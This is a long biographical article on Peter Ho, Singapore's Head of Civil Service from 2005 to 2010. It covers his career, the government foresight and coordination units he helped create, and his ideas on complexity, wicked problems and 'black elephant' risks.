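# Peter Ho: Singapore's Head of Civil Service from 2005 to 2010 and advocate of government foresight

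## Career from naval officer to Head of Civil Service and adviser

Peter Ho Hak Ean is a retired Singaporean civil servant and former naval officer. He was the top appointed official first at the defence ministry and then at the foreign ministry, and was Head of Civil Service from 2005 to 2010. Since retiring he has advised the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), the Singapore government's foresight unit. Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions, not to predict what will happen. Readers are most likely to come across Ho as a speaker on how governments prepare for shocks, or in accounts of Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS), the software and programme Singapore has used since 2004 to search for early signs of change.

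### The Administrative Service and its top posts

Singapore's public service employs about 158,000 people in 16 ministries and more than 50 statutory boards, which are public agencies with their own boards and staff. About 89,000 of them work in the ministries and form the civil service proper, according to *The Singapore Public Service*, a page on the government's recruitment site, Careers@Gov. The Administrative Service, a corps within the civil service, had only 200 to 300 officers, according to a paper that cites work from 2019 and was written for the ACCSM+3 symposium, a meeting on the civil services of South-East Asia and its neighbours.

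Administrative Officers are generalists. The Public Service Division's *The Singapore Administrative Service* describes them as "experts in the business of government" who develop national policies and carry them out under the guidance of the elected government. The Public Service Commission selects them, and the service then moves them from one field to another to prepare them for the top posts. For example, Pang Kin Keong, who became the top official at the law ministry on the day Ho retired, had a degree in electrical engineering, and his previous post was director of the Internal Security Department.

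The state chose most Administrative Officers when they were young and paid for their degrees through government scholarships. In *Profile of Administrative Officers in the Public Service*, a written reply to Parliament, Chan (2023), the minister in charge of the public service, put the share without a government scholarship at about 11% at the end of 2022, up from about 7% ten years before. In 2003, the service stopped taking fresh graduates directly, and officers now generally spend some years elsewhere in government first. Ho joined long before that change, but he too had worked elsewhere first, in the armed forces.

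The Permanent Secretary is the most senior civil servant in a ministry. He or she runs the ministry's staff and answers to the minister, who is a politician. Larger ministries may have two Permanent Secretaries, and the title includes the field in brackets, as in Permanent Secretary (Defence). A Deputy Secretary ranks one step below. The Head of Civil Service ranks above all of them but usually holds another post as well. When Leo Yip became Head in 2017, for example, he also held three Permanent Secretary titles, all in the Prime Minister's Office or in security coordination, according to the Public Service Division's *Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2017).

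### From the navy to the foreign ministry

Ho joined the Singapore Armed Forces in 1973 on one of their overseas scholarships and took an honours degree in engineering at Cambridge. The main source for his career is the Public Service Division's *Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries*, the press release of 12 August 2010 that announced his retirement. It is also the best evidence for his age, which it gives as 56, so he was born between August 1953 and August 1954. That makes 1954 a safer birth year to give than 1955, which appears in some biographical summaries.

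Ho trained as an infantry officer and moved to the navy in 1976, where he commanded the patrol craft RSS *Daring*, according to *Distinction and Daring* (2016), a profile in the Public Service Division's magazine, *Challenge*. The other posts the division lists from his years in the armed forces and the defence ministry were desk jobs. He headed the Naval Intelligence Department, the Naval Plans Department and then the Joint Plans Department, and later became Director (Policy).

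In 1982 Ho transferred to the Administrative Service, as other officers have done. Chee Wee Kiong, who became second Permanent Secretary at the foreign ministry when Ho left, had also joined the armed forces on an overseas scholarship and made the same transfer in 1999. Ho stayed at the Ministry of Defence after his transfer, becoming Deputy Secretary (Policy) in 1989. He moved to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1990, again as a Deputy Secretary.

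Official accounts differ on which post Ho held when he returned to defence in 1995. In 2010 the Public Service Division listed him as Permanent Secretary (Defence) from 1995 until 2004. In 2016 Challenge, which the division publishes, listed him as Permanent Secretary (Defence Development) from 1995 and as Permanent Secretary (Defence) only from 2000. The posts are separate. Defence Development, as the name suggests, deals with building up the forces' equipment and technology, while the Permanent Secretary (Defence) heads the ministry's civil servants.

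The magazine's version is probably right. It is more detailed, and the press release covers the nine years in half a sentence, so it could easily have merged two titles. Ho also received a medal in 1997 for his part in modernising Singapore's defence capability, which would fit someone in charge of equipment, though it would fit the other post nearly as well. On either account, he spent nine years as a Permanent Secretary in the ministry, but it is unclear whether he led its civil servants for all nine or only for the last four.

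In 2004 Ho took two posts at once. As Permanent Secretary (Foreign Affairs), he ran the foreign ministry's staff. As Permanent Secretary (National Security and Intelligence Coordination) in the Prime Minister's Office, he was responsible for getting security and intelligence agencies under different ministries to work together. He set up the National Security Coordination Secretariat to do this.

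### Head of Civil Service, 2005 to 2010

The following year Ho became Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretary (Special Duties) in the Prime Minister's Office, while keeping the two posts he already had. For five years he held all four titles and was responsible for the whole civil service, the foreign ministry and the coordination of national security. When he retired on 1 September 2010, the government gave the foreign ministry to Bilahari Kausikan, until then its second Permanent Secretary. Peter Ong received the other three titles and continued to run the finance ministry, so he also held four.

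The fullest official assessment of these years came from Teo Chee Hean, then Deputy Prime Minister and the minister in charge of the civil service. Teo called Ho "a strong proponent for a networked government" who had pushed agencies to work together on national issues. He also credited Ho with codifying good governance so that officers could learn from past experience, and with strategy reviews that strengthened the foreign ministry. The Public Service Division issued this farewell tribute in the release announcing Ho's retirement. The tribute is good evidence of what the government valued in Ho but much weaker evidence of results, since Teo gave no measure of how much agencies had changed.

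Ho publicly defended the changes that the government made to civil servants' pay in October 2007. These made pay follow the market more closely and added a "Growth Bonus" for years of exceptional economic performance, with more of the money going to better performers. In a statement released by the Public Service Division (2007), Ho argued that demands on the service had grown and that, with competition for talent now global, it "must attract its fair share of capable people".

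This came during a much angrier argument over pay for the most senior posts. In April 2007 Teo had presented a separate round of increases to Parliament in a statement titled *A Government That Works for Singapore* (2007). The increases covered ministers, judges and Administrative Officers, the corps to which Ho belonged. The first step raised the salary for one senior grade to 1.6 million Singapore dollars. A second, in January 2008, raised annual salaries by between 4% and 21%, according to the Public Service Division's *Administrative Officers, Political, Judicial and Statutory Appointment Holders* (2007).

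Critics thought the state was paying too much. A column that July in Asia Times (2007) described Singapore's officials as overpaid and a warning to the rest of Asia. The columnist also thought that low pay in India's state-owned companies had driven good managers away, which is close to the argument Ho would make in October. Denise Phua, a member of parliament from the ruling party, recalled in a 2012 speech, *Salaries for a Capable and Committed Government*, that she had been "very uneasy" during the 2007 debate, and she called ministers' pay one of the most divisive subjects in the country. These critics objected to a policy that ministers had decided and that benefited Ho's corps, but none of them singled him out.

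### The leaked cables of 2010

Ho's name came up in a diplomatic row three months after he retired. In December 2010 newspapers of the Australian group Fairfax Media published extracts from US diplomatic cables that they had obtained from WikiLeaks. The extracts concerned talks between American and Singaporean officials in 2008 and 2009, when Ho was still at the foreign ministry. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he had described Najib Razak, the prime minister of Malaysia, as "an opportunist" who "would not hesitate" to criticise Singapore when it suited him. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, carried the same quotation, but both outlets were repeating what Fairfax had published, so neither independently confirms it. The coverage attributed harsher remarks about Japan, India and Thailand to other Singaporean diplomats.

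Malaysia protested formally on 14 December. A spokesman for Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) called the reports "American interpretations of confidential conversations", some of them from third parties, and declined on principle to comment on leaks. The Hindu reported that the ministry also answered Malaysia's specific complaints, saying that the alleged remarks "did not tally with our own records" and that one of the supposed meetings had never happened. The paper added that WikiLeaks had not put the full text of these cables on its own site.

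On 10 January 2011, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked in Singapore's Parliament how the leaks had affected relations with neighbouring countries. George Yeo, the foreign minister, replied that he had telephoned his Malaysian counterpart and told him of "significant inaccuracies" in some of the reports, and that no further protest had followed. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs George Yeo's replies* (2011), he also argued that diplomats must be able to share fears and dark scenarios with people they trust, sometimes without supporting evidence, and said that Singapore would now have to be more guarded with American diplomats.

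Neither the minister nor his ministry said in these replies which passages they considered inaccurate, so it is unclear whether they were disputing the words attributed to Ho. Refusing all comment on leaks while calling them wrong is also a little awkward. The quotation is best treated as a second-hand account of a private conversation, and Singapore has contested that account in general terms. If the quotation is accurate, Ho, a senior official, spoke bluntly about a neighbour in confidence, and the complaint against him is that he was tactless.

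### Adviser and chairman

Ho went straight from the civil service into advisory work. Before the government announced his retirement, he had agreed to become Senior Advisor to the CSF, which he had helped to found in 2009, and a Senior Fellow at the Civil Service College, where Singapore trains its officials. In 2016 he told Challenge that he met the CSF team every week and often lectured at the college and at universities in Singapore and abroad.

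His longest later post was at the Urban Redevelopment Authority, the statutory board that plans how Singapore uses its land. He joined its board on 1 December 2011 and chaired it from 1 April 2012 to 31 March 2025. While he was chairman, several reviews took place of the two plans that govern building in the city, the Long-Term Plan, which looks decades ahead, and the more detailed Master Plan. Ho also led the authority's panel of foreign and local experts. In 2022 the government made the authority its centre of expertise in digital tools for urban planning, serving all agencies.

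These details come from the Ministry of National Development's *Appointment of New Chairperson and Members to the Urban Redevelopment Authority Board* (2025), which praised his "strategic guidance" but did not attribute any particular planning decision to him. One would expect this, since the chairman presides over the board while a chief executive runs the authority day to day. His successor, Ow Foong Pheng, became chairperson on the day she retired as Permanent Secretary (National Development), continuing the practice of giving such posts to retired Permanent Secretaries.

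Ho was also the 2016/17 S R Nathan Fellow at the Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank within the National University of Singapore, and gave a series of public lectures on governance in April and May 2017. In an interview before the lectures, published as *Calm in the Eye of the Storm*, he told the institute's Fern Yu (2017) how the work of a civil servant had changed. He thought officials in the 1970s and 1980s had felt free to make bold decisions without precedent, and that in a poor country the right decisions brought quick gains. Their successors had much more to lose, he said, because "a bad miscalculation can mean losing it all", but he still wanted them to take risks. He told younger officers that their job was "not to just follow the rules" but to improve Singapore's position. This was unusual advice from a former head of the civil service, and it fit the case for experiment he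 was making in his advisory work.

He has held many smaller posts. The Lee Kuan Yew World City Prize's undated *Biography — Peter Ho* lists those that seem to be current. It probably dates from after March 2025, because it leaves out the Urban Redevelopment Authority. It still describes him as Senior Advisor to the CSF and Senior Fellow at the college. He chairs the Social Science Research Council, the governing council of a research campus called CREATE, the board of the national space office, the National Gallery Singapore, and bodies that oversee research in precision medicine and new materials. He also chairs the prize's council.

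Ho formerly held several other posts. He was the first chairman of the Maritime and Port Authority. A biography from his years at the planning authority, on the website of the science conference Falling Walls, lists him as a trustee of the National University of Singapore and an adviser to two foreign companies, the Norwegian oil producer Statoil and the consultancy McKinsey (through its Center for Government). The more recent biography omits the trustee and adviser roles.

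After the 1997 medal, Ho received the Meritorious Service Medal in 2007 for his leadership of the public service. In 2016 he received the Distinguished Service Order, the only one awarded among the 3,959 people on the National Day list. He received the Order of Nila Utama (With High Distinction) in 2024 for what the Ministry of National Development counted as more than 50 years in public service. The Public Service Division had counted 34 years in 2010. The two figures are consistent only if the ministry counted from his scholarship in 1973 and the division from 1976, the year he went to the navy.

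## The coordination and foresight units he helped to build

Ho helped create several units meant to make Singapore's ministries question their plans and work together. He started some of them, but others grew out of existing bodies. Official accounts rarely separate his contribution from his colleagues'.

### The Future Systems Directorate

The Ministry of Defence set up its Future Systems Directorate in 2003, while Ho was a Permanent Secretary there. The directorate was meant to challenge military orthodoxy, so the ministry kept it apart from normal procedure.

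Ho explained the reasoning in a 2025 speech, published by the Centre for Strategic Futures as *Navigating Complexity Through Imagination*. In a large bureaucracy, a new idea passes up through several layers of review, and each layer tends to make it safer and closer to existing policy. Ho proposed letting people with radical ideas work outside the standard procedures, while still funding them and linking them to the organisation's mission. They would also need different measures of success, longer deadlines and more room to fail than an operational unit could have. His main example was DARPA, the US defence research agency, which he credited with producing the internet.

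According to Ho, the directorate caused friction inside the ministry, and its experiments led to what Singapore calls its "third-generation" armed forces. The term refers to ships, aircraft and ground units that share information and fight as one force. Cyberpioneer's *Building Blocks of 3rd Generation SAF* (2009) reported that Teo, then defence minister, watched drones, artillery, Apache helicopters and F-16 fighters operate together in this way that year.

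In his 2010 farewell tribute, issued by the Public Service Division, Teo credited Ho with starting this transformation. Neither Teo nor Ho named a particular concept that began in the directorate. The new equipment is also weak evidence of the directorate's influence. *Conversations for the Future* (2011), the Public Service Division's official history of strategic planning in Singapore, says the defence ministry has to look 10 to 15 years ahead when it buys equipment, so it had probably chosen many of the ships and aircraft in service by 2009 before the directorate existed. Any influence the directorate had was more likely on how the forces used and connected them.

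A separate unit can also produce ideas that everyone else ignores. MINDEF evidently still thinks this risk is worth taking, since it has a directorate of the same kind today. The stated task of its *Future Systems Technology Directorate* is to develop "game-changing concepts and disruptive technologies" for the armed forces.

### The National Security Coordination Secretariat

Singapore set up the National Security Coordination Secretariat in response to terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Singapore foiled plots by Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant network active across South-East Asia. Until then the defence ministry had dealt with external threats and the Ministry of Home Affairs with internal ones, and no central body directed both. Jemaah Islamiyah had members, money and training camps in several countries, so it was both an internal and an external threat.

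Sources give both 1999 and 2004 as the start of the secretariat because two bodies had similar names. The National Security Coordination Centre's *The Fight Against Terror* (2004), the country's first published account of the new arrangements, distinguishes them. In 1999 the government formed a National Security Secretariat to strengthen links between the security agencies, and in August 2004 it renamed this unit the National Security Coordination Centre. The National Security Coordination Secretariat was a new body in the Prime Minister's Office, placed above the centre in 2004 and headed by Ho. The official release is therefore right that Ho set up the secretariat, but he inherited a unit that had been doing part of the work for five years.

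He also inherited the Joint Counter Terrorism Centre, which assessed terrorist threats by combining information from different intelligence agencies. The National Security Coordination Centre handled policy, planning and horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of change. Its officers came on secondment from the defence ministry, the armed forces, the police, the civil defence force, the foreign intelligence service and the information ministry.

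Ho chaired a committee of Permanent Secretaries that coordinated security policy and answered to a committee of ministers. He also chaired a committee that coordinated intelligence on terrorism. The secretariat set policy but left operations to the agencies. The government rejected merging the agencies because national security involved too many bodies to combine. To get officials used to working together, the National Security Coordination Centre planned a course for senior security staff and a yearly seminar.

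Bernard Loo, a strategy scholar at Nanyang Technological University, saw several ways this could fail. In an August 2004 commentary for RSIS, the university's school of international studies, he called turf battles almost inevitable. He also expected the agencies to have trouble judging each other's intelligence, because they gathered it by different methods. Loo thought counter-terrorism would require defence ministry officers to change how they thought, because soldiers learn to seek a decisive victory, whereas the police mostly try to prevent incidents. He recommended a strong leader who could impose an agenda on the agencies.

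Loo wrote within weeks of the launch, so these were predictions. The secretariat still exists and describes much the same role for itself today, which at least suggests that later governments found it useful.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planning means writing a few contrasting accounts of the future and testing policies against each one. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell pioneered the method. In his introduction to the official history, Ho recalled that in the 1980s, as a Deputy Secretary at the defence ministry, he wrote a paper suggesting that Singapore try it. The ministry began experimenting with the method in the late 1980s. It is unclear whether Ho wrote his paper before the first experiments, because he became a Deputy Secretary only in 1989 and the history's account begins in 1988.

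The rest of the government adopted the method slowly, deciding to experiment with it in 1991 and approving it for long-term planning in 1993. Officials went to London to learn from Shell's planning group, and Singapore joined the Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy whose other members were companies. In 1995 the work moved from the defence ministry to a new Scenario Planning Office under the Prime Minister. Ho was at the defence ministry for the next nine years, while others ran the office, including Chan Lai Fung, later a Permanent Secretary. He can fairly claim to have promoted the idea early, but other people did most of the work of building the national system.

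A national scenario exercise takes about two years, according to the Public Service Division. A team of officials from different agencies first researches "driving forces", the trends most likely to affect Singapore. The team interviews ministers, Permanent Secretaries and people outside government, and regularly asks senior officials to comment on its findings. It then writes the scenarios. The government repeats the exercise every three to five years and commissions narrower studies in between, for example on climate change.

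For example, while preparing the first national scenarios, in 1997, the planners found that decision-makers already paid close attention to geopolitics and the economy, but much less to national identity and community ties. They therefore wrote scenarios about these neglected subjects. "Hotel Singapore" described a rich, cosmopolitan city to which few people felt attached, where citizens behaved like hotel guests on a short stay. In "A Home Divided", people had strong identities, but more as members of particular communities than as Singaporeans.

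A ministry would examine how its existing plans would fare in each scenario, without treating either as a forecast. A policy of attracting skilled foreigners, for instance, might make Hotel Singapore richer while giving nobody a reason to stay. In the same year, the government began requiring every ministry to conduct such reviews, under a process called "Scenarios to Strategy". This was a sensible attempt to ensure that the scenarios were used, though the division's account of the 1997 exercise does not name any policy that changed because of it.

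Planners using this method had not anticipated the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the September 2001 attacks or the SARS epidemic of 2003. Ho thought that they relied too much on extending current trends, and a two-year exercise left little chance to update the results. His dissatisfaction led to RAHS, the horizon-scanning programme, in 2004.

That same year the government introduced a common framework for managing risk across ministries, based on one from the defence ministry. The first version covered so many connected risks that some senior officials called it an incomprehensible "spaghetti bowl". Later versions kept only the risks that could seriously damage several areas of national life.

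### Scenario Planning Plus and the Centre for Strategic Futures

By 2008 Singapore had scenario planning, horizon scanning and a risk framework, but different offices ran them. That December, officials at the National Security Coordination Centre developed a plan for a "Centre for Strategic Anticipation" to bring the three together. It opened in early 2009 as the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), within the Public Service Division of the Prime Minister's Office. The government calls Ho "instrumental" in its creation.

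In *Thinking About the Future* (2010), an article in the Civil Service College's journal ETHOS, Ho argued that a government run purely for efficiency has nothing to spare when a shock comes, so it should pay for some "fat" and direct it to specific purposes. One such purpose was to support "a small but dedicated group of people to think about the future", free from daily business. The CSF was that group, and it has its own head but began under the director of the Strategic Policy Office, the renamed scenario office, with an advisory board of senior civil servants.

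One of the Centre for Strategic Futures' first products was Scenario Planning Plus, a toolkit that kept scenarios but added methods for the work before and after them. *Foresight*, the Centre's glossary for officials, with a foreword by Ho, divides the toolkit into six parts that a team can use in any order.

| Part | What officials do | Example of a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defining focus | Decide which issues matter most | Cynefin framework: sorts problems by how clear cause and effect are |
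| Environmental scanning | Look for new information and views | Delphi method: questions experts over several rounds |
| Sense-making | Work out what the findings mean for their agency | Causal layered analysis: looks for the beliefs beneath a visible problem |
| Developing possible futures | Write the scenarios | Morphological analysis: discards combinations of conditions that could not occur together |
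| Designing strategies | Draw up plans and test them | Back-casting: starts from an imagined future and works back to the present |
| Monitoring | Check which future seems to be arriving | Signposts: events or trends to watch for |

Back-casting proved popular. At a workshop in May 2010, senior officials described the futures they most wanted and most feared for Singapore, then worked out what could lead to each. Several said the exercise had raised questions they had not considered, especially about society and values. The planners had found the same subjects neglected in 1997, and after 13 years of scenarios they apparently still were.

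The CSF also keeps a list of "emerging strategic issues". Staff collect ideas from research and interviews inside and outside government, and senior officials then vote on them, considering how much each issue would affect Singapore, how likely it is, and how much it would surprise agencies. The last criterion is unusual and useful, but to apply it officials have to identify their own blind spots. The centre recognised this difficulty and kept monitoring issues that had lost the vote.

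The CSF and the trade ministry developed a series of training workshops called FutureCraft. The first teaches scenario planning, and the second teaches the newer tools. Others cover running a discussion, presenting results and recognising biases in one's own thinking. The centre has also used games and props. On the first working day of 2011, government planners received a mock newspaper meant to get them thinking about 2012.

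The centre had no power to make ministries use any of this, so it relied on persuasion. In October 2009 it set up the Strategic Futures Network, to which each ministry sent a Deputy Secretary, someone senior enough to assign staff and money. The Head of Civil Service chaired its meetings every two months, so Ho led it for its first year. Junior officials had their own meetings, called Sandbox, where they could show each other unfinished work. By 2011 the finance and environment ministries and the public housing board had set up futures units. These units are the best evidence that the centre influenced how ministries were organised, though a ministry can set up a futures unit and still ignore its advice.

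The centre described itself as "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of government, a phrase it borrowed from Shell's planners. It considered this the right balance for a unit that had to challenge conventional thinking from the inside.

### Whole-of-government working

"Whole-of-government" is Singapore's term for ministries sharing information and acting together on a problem that none can handle alone. The main example from Ho's time as Head of Civil Service is World Singapore, which the government began in 2005. It had 19 project teams, each led by a Permanent Secretary and with members from different agencies. The teams were to find new opportunities for Singapore abroad using "Blue Ocean" thinking, a business theory that advises firms to look for markets without competitors.

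Putting Permanent Secretaries in charge made sense because they controlled staff and budgets, and each now had a reason to care about work outside his or her own ministry. The Public Service Division credited the teams with winning political support and money for new ideas and with teaching officials to work across ministries. It did not list the ideas that the government adopted, so World Singapore is better evidence of how Ho's service organised such work than of what the work achieved.

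Funding was the other way to make cooperation last. The Strategic Policy Office worked with the finance ministry to link strategic planning to the yearly budget. Each ministry received a block budget, which capped its total spending but let it set its own priorities. The link was meant to ensure that the risks planners identified also received funding, but a ministry that controls its own block budget can still put its own goals first.

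### Evidence that the units worked

Much of the praise for these units comes from people who worked with Ho. The largest collection is *Peter Ho's Menagerie* (2024), a book of essays for his 70th birthday by people its publisher, World Scientific, describes as his friends and collaborators. Teo wrote the foreword, and Jeanette Kwek, the head of the CSF, was one of the four editors. Peter Schwartz and David Snowden, who had advised Singapore on scenarios and complexity, contributed chapters. George Yeo, the former foreign minister, recalled in his endorsement that Ho had agreed to manage Yeo's short-lived 2011 presidential campaign. These people know well what Ho was trying to do, but they are not well placed to judge whether it worked.

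Covid-19 is a harder test, because Singapore's planners knew that a pandemic was a danger. They had lived through SARS, and by 2011 their risk material included disease outbreaks.

In his 2025 speech, Ho said the government was quick to treat Covid-19 as a national crisis because of its experience of SARS and "years of scenario planning and cross-agency collaboration". The government did move fast. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023), the health ministry noticed reports of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. A taskforce of ministers and a group of senior officials were in place on 22 January 2020, a day before Singapore confirmed its first case.

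It is much less clear that scenario planning was the reason. The group of senior officials belonged to a Ministry of Home Affairs crisis system that grew out of arrangements dating from 1978, long before any of Ho's units existed. The experience of SARS alone might also explain the speed. The Public Service Division wrote in 2011 that, without SARS, Singapore would have reacted less aggressively to the 2009 H1N1 flu outbreak.

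The record on preparation is worse. Ho conceded in the same speech that lockdowns, the effects of social isolation and the difficulty of managing information had exceeded Singapore's planning assumptions. The Prime Minister's Office was blunter, concluding that the government had modelled its preparations on SARS and "had not adequately challenged certain assumptions". SARS was a short outbreak that spread mainly in hospitals, so Singapore had planned for hospitals and kept most of its medical stockpiles there. But Covid-19 spread through the whole community and lasted for years.

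This counts against the foresight system, because scenario planning is meant to challenge assumptions. The 2011 history, which CSF staff had helped to write, warned that governments sometimes learn the wrong lessons from a crisis, but this evidently did not change how the government prepared for a pandemic.

Cooperation between agencies was uneven too. The virus spread quickly through migrant workers' crowded dormitories, and the government later admitted that the outbreak could have overwhelmed the health system. Asia News Network's *Singapore flags errors, good calls and lessons* (2023) called the government's handling of the outbreak a near disaster. Officials spent much time cleaning and merging data to track the outbreak, because institutions had not organised their records for sharing. The White Paper also found that the government should have brought in its central digital agencies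 sooner. Whole-of-government working, which Ho had made a priority more than a decade earlier, was meant to solve such problems.

Singapore's results were nevertheless good by international standards. Wong (2023), then Deputy Prime Minister, told Parliament in *Closing Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong at the Debate on the Motion* that about 300 people per million had died of Covid-19 by the end of 2022, counting only recorded deaths, while some countries had lost five or ten times as many. On the same day the health minister, Ong (2023), in *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, added an estimated 2,000 deaths above the normal trend to the 1,711 recorded ones, which more than doubles the total. Wong credited the low death rate mainly to keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed, with the help of vaccines, border controls and social restrictions. None of this shows how much the foresight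 units contributed. An opposition member, Giam (2023), in *Singapore's Covid-19 Response*, argued that healthcare capacity had been stretched even before the pandemic.

The White Paper is not independent of Ho either. In late 2021 the government asked him to review its response up to August of that year, and the Prime Minister's Office drew on his findings but did not publish his report. In *Singapore's COVID-19 Response*, Singh (2023), the leader of the opposition, called the White Paper "a secondary document" and asked for the original, with any secrets removed. Wong replied that the White Paper already contained whatever was relevant and fit for release. People outside government therefore cannot tell which criticisms were Ho's, or whether he examined the units he had helped to build. To its credit, the government openly criticised its own planning in the published version.

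One of its remedies was another planning unit, a separate team that the government promised would think several steps ahead in future pandemics while other officials deal with the emergency. Ho had written in 2010 that long-term planning and crisis work need different skills, so the need for a new team does not necessarily mean that the CSF failed at its own job. But after some thirty years of practising foresight, the government still had to improvise much of its planning during Covid-19.

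## His account of why governments are taken by surprise

Ho has spent much of his retirement explaining why even governments that plan ahead are taken by surprise. He argues that a modern society has too many interacting parts for anyone to calculate what it will do next. Officials add to the difficulty because they judge risks by recent experience, filter out dissent and keep information inside their own ministries. As a result, governments fail to foresee some dangers and do nothing about others they can see.

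He made this argument at greatest length in four lectures for the Institute of Policy Studies in April and May 2017. *The Challenges of Governance in a Complex World*, published that December, collects the lectures and highlights of the audience discussions. Ho returned to the subject in a keynote speech at Singapore's ArtScience Museum on 15 November 2025. The Centre for Strategic Futures published the speech.

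### Complex problems and wicked problems

Ho separates complex problems from complicated ones. A jet engine is complicated because building one takes great expertise, but engineers know the physical laws involved, and the engine responds the same way each time. A city is complex because it consists of huge numbers of people who react to one another. A planner who understood every resident separately still could not work out what they would do together. Their interactions produce outcomes that nobody can know until they happen. Ho used the scientific term for this, "emergence", in his first lecture, which Yong (2017) covered for The Straits Times in *Hunting Black Swans & Taming Black Elephants*.

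In a complex system, a small disturbance can also have large effects far away. Ho told Yu before the lectures that urbanisation, globalisation and social media were making the world more complex at an accelerating rate, and in the first lecture he concluded that shocks would become more frequent. He inferred this from the growing number of connections, not from a count of shocks over time. Connections can also offer protection, since a country with many suppliers can replace one that fails.

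Ho compared Boston with Detroit in his third lecture, excerpted in IPS Commons' *Singapore's Future, and Lessons from Boston*. Boston had artisans, banks, insurers and a university from its early days as a port, so when shipping declined it could turn to manufacturing and later to technology and finance. Detroit depended heavily on manufacturing and had much less to fall back on. He concluded that Singapore should sometimes add complexity by connecting different parts of its economy.

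A wicked problem is one that people cannot agree how to define, let alone solve. Ho (2017) took the term from the design theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. The people affected want different things, no single agency is responsible for the whole problem, and solving one part often makes another worse. Climate change is one of his examples. A carbon price may cut emissions but hurt particular industries, and nuclear power produces little carbon but leaves dangerous waste. Governments tend to divide such a problem among their agencies, and Ho thinks this often leads to duplicated work and sometimes to new wicked problems.

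### Why officials miss or ignore warnings

People overestimate the likelihood of events they remember easily, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Risk Communication in the Real World*, presented at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, Ho (2018) illustrated this with research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Driving long distances is more dangerous than flying, and Gigerenzer estimated that an extra 1,600 people died in car accidents in the following year.

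Officials also notice evidence that fits what they already believe. A ministry tends to judge risks by its own goals, even when its actions create dangers for others. Ho emphasises denial most. Leaders have a strong urge not to believe in a risk that would force their organisation to abandon its plans.

Some officials may see the danger and still have good reasons to keep quiet. Ho wrote in ETHOS in 2010 that a planner who presents radical possibilities risks looking unrealistic, and so has an incentive to make them more palatable. Piney (2020), writing for project managers, similarly wrote that people who avert a disaster find it hard to justify the effort afterwards, so ignoring the risk and later finding a scapegoat can be safer for them. Training can make officials more aware of their biases, but an official who is keeping quiet to protect a career needs different rewards. In his later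 talks, Ho has said more about biases than about incentives.

### Black swans and black elephants

A black swan, in Nassim Taleb's sense, is a rare, hard-to-predict event with a very large effect. A "black elephant" combines this with the "elephant in the room", the obvious problem that nobody mentions. Everyone can see the danger but nobody will tackle it, and when it causes damage, Ho says, "we all feign surprise and shock".

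Ho did not invent the term "black elephant". By December 2016, Ho (2016), in *Society at Risk*, was speaking of "taming black elephants". At the launch of the 2017 book, Teo (2017), in *DPM Teo Chee Hean at the book launch*, credited him with combining the two animals. But Word Spy's *black elephant*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, includes a 2009 quotation crediting Lloyd Davis with coining the term. Postnormal Times' *Black Elephant* quotes a definition by Vinay Gupta from the same year. PRY, a Finnish project-management association, suggests that Gupta and Dougald Hine coined it at a British meeting in 2010, but the 2009 quotations are earlier. The investor Adam Sweidan, another possible source, was using it in 2014. On this evidence, Davis has the best claim, and Ho adopted the term and helped to spread it in Singapore.

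Gupta defines a black elephant more strictly than Ho does, as an event that is extremely likely and that experts have widely predicted. People can check whether an event meets this definition without relying on anyone's memory of what "everyone" knew.

Ho's best example is probably the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. Polls showed a close race, yet he said the Treasury had made no plans for a vote to leave. The Bank of England had, and Ho guessed that its Canadian governor, Mark Carney, could consider the question less emotionally. A simpler explanation is that the government was campaigning to stay, and visible preparations for leaving would have weakened its case. Either way, the risk had a known date and a substantial probability, and the Bank's plans showed that preparation was possible.

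### The Ever Given and Fukushima

The container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021. In his 2025 keynote, published by the Centre for Strategic Futures, Ho said that the accident caused a week-long traffic jam of more than 400 vessels and disrupted supply chains for months, adding to an existing shortage of computer chips. He called it a black elephant, quoting a description of it as a "worst-case scenario that many saw coming".

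Ho did not say who had foreseen the accident, what they had recommended or who had refused to act. Anyone could see that a large ship might block a narrow canal, but the effect on chip supplies was much harder to foresee. Ho also presented the accident as a small disturbance with large, unpredictable consequences, which would make it more like a black swan. His account shows at most that people could see the hazard, not that anyone pretended they couldn't.

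Ho used the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011 to show how officials give too much weight to recent events. He said that a 2007 review of the plant's safety guidelines relied on data from a 1938 earthquake. He said the reviewers dismissed a much larger earthquake in 869 as "too historical", despite archaeological evidence, and that the 2011 tsunami closely matched that earlier event. This account relies on Ho, who cited no source for the review.

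If he is right about them, Fukushima fits the definition of a black elephant much better than the Ever Given does, although he did not call it one. There was physical evidence of a specific danger, and a specific group considered it and set it aside four years before the disaster. Ho's explanation fits less well, because by 2007 the 1938 earthquake was 69 years old and hardly fresh in anyone's memory. The reviewers may have preferred it because they had better data on it. Ho wrote in 2010 that planners have this habit of focusing on what they can model and discounting the rest. Cost is another possible reason, since planning for a larger earthquake would have required stronger defences.

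Black elephants are also much easier to identify after the event. According to Edge's *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, people make up explanations for black swans afterwards, which makes the events look more predictable than they were. A black swan can therefore look like a black elephant in hindsight. In 2018 Ho used the 2008 financial crisis to introduce black elephants, because people had ignored those who foresaw it. In 2025 he used the same crisis as an example of emergence, an outcome that "few anticipated".

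Ho thought the Thai floods of 2011 were arguably a black elephant, because the Chao Phraya river floods often, yet the insurance industry had not modelled the risk. But he added that connecting a flood in Thailand to major disruptions of global supply chains would have taken "a big leap of imagination", which makes the economic damage closer to a black swan.

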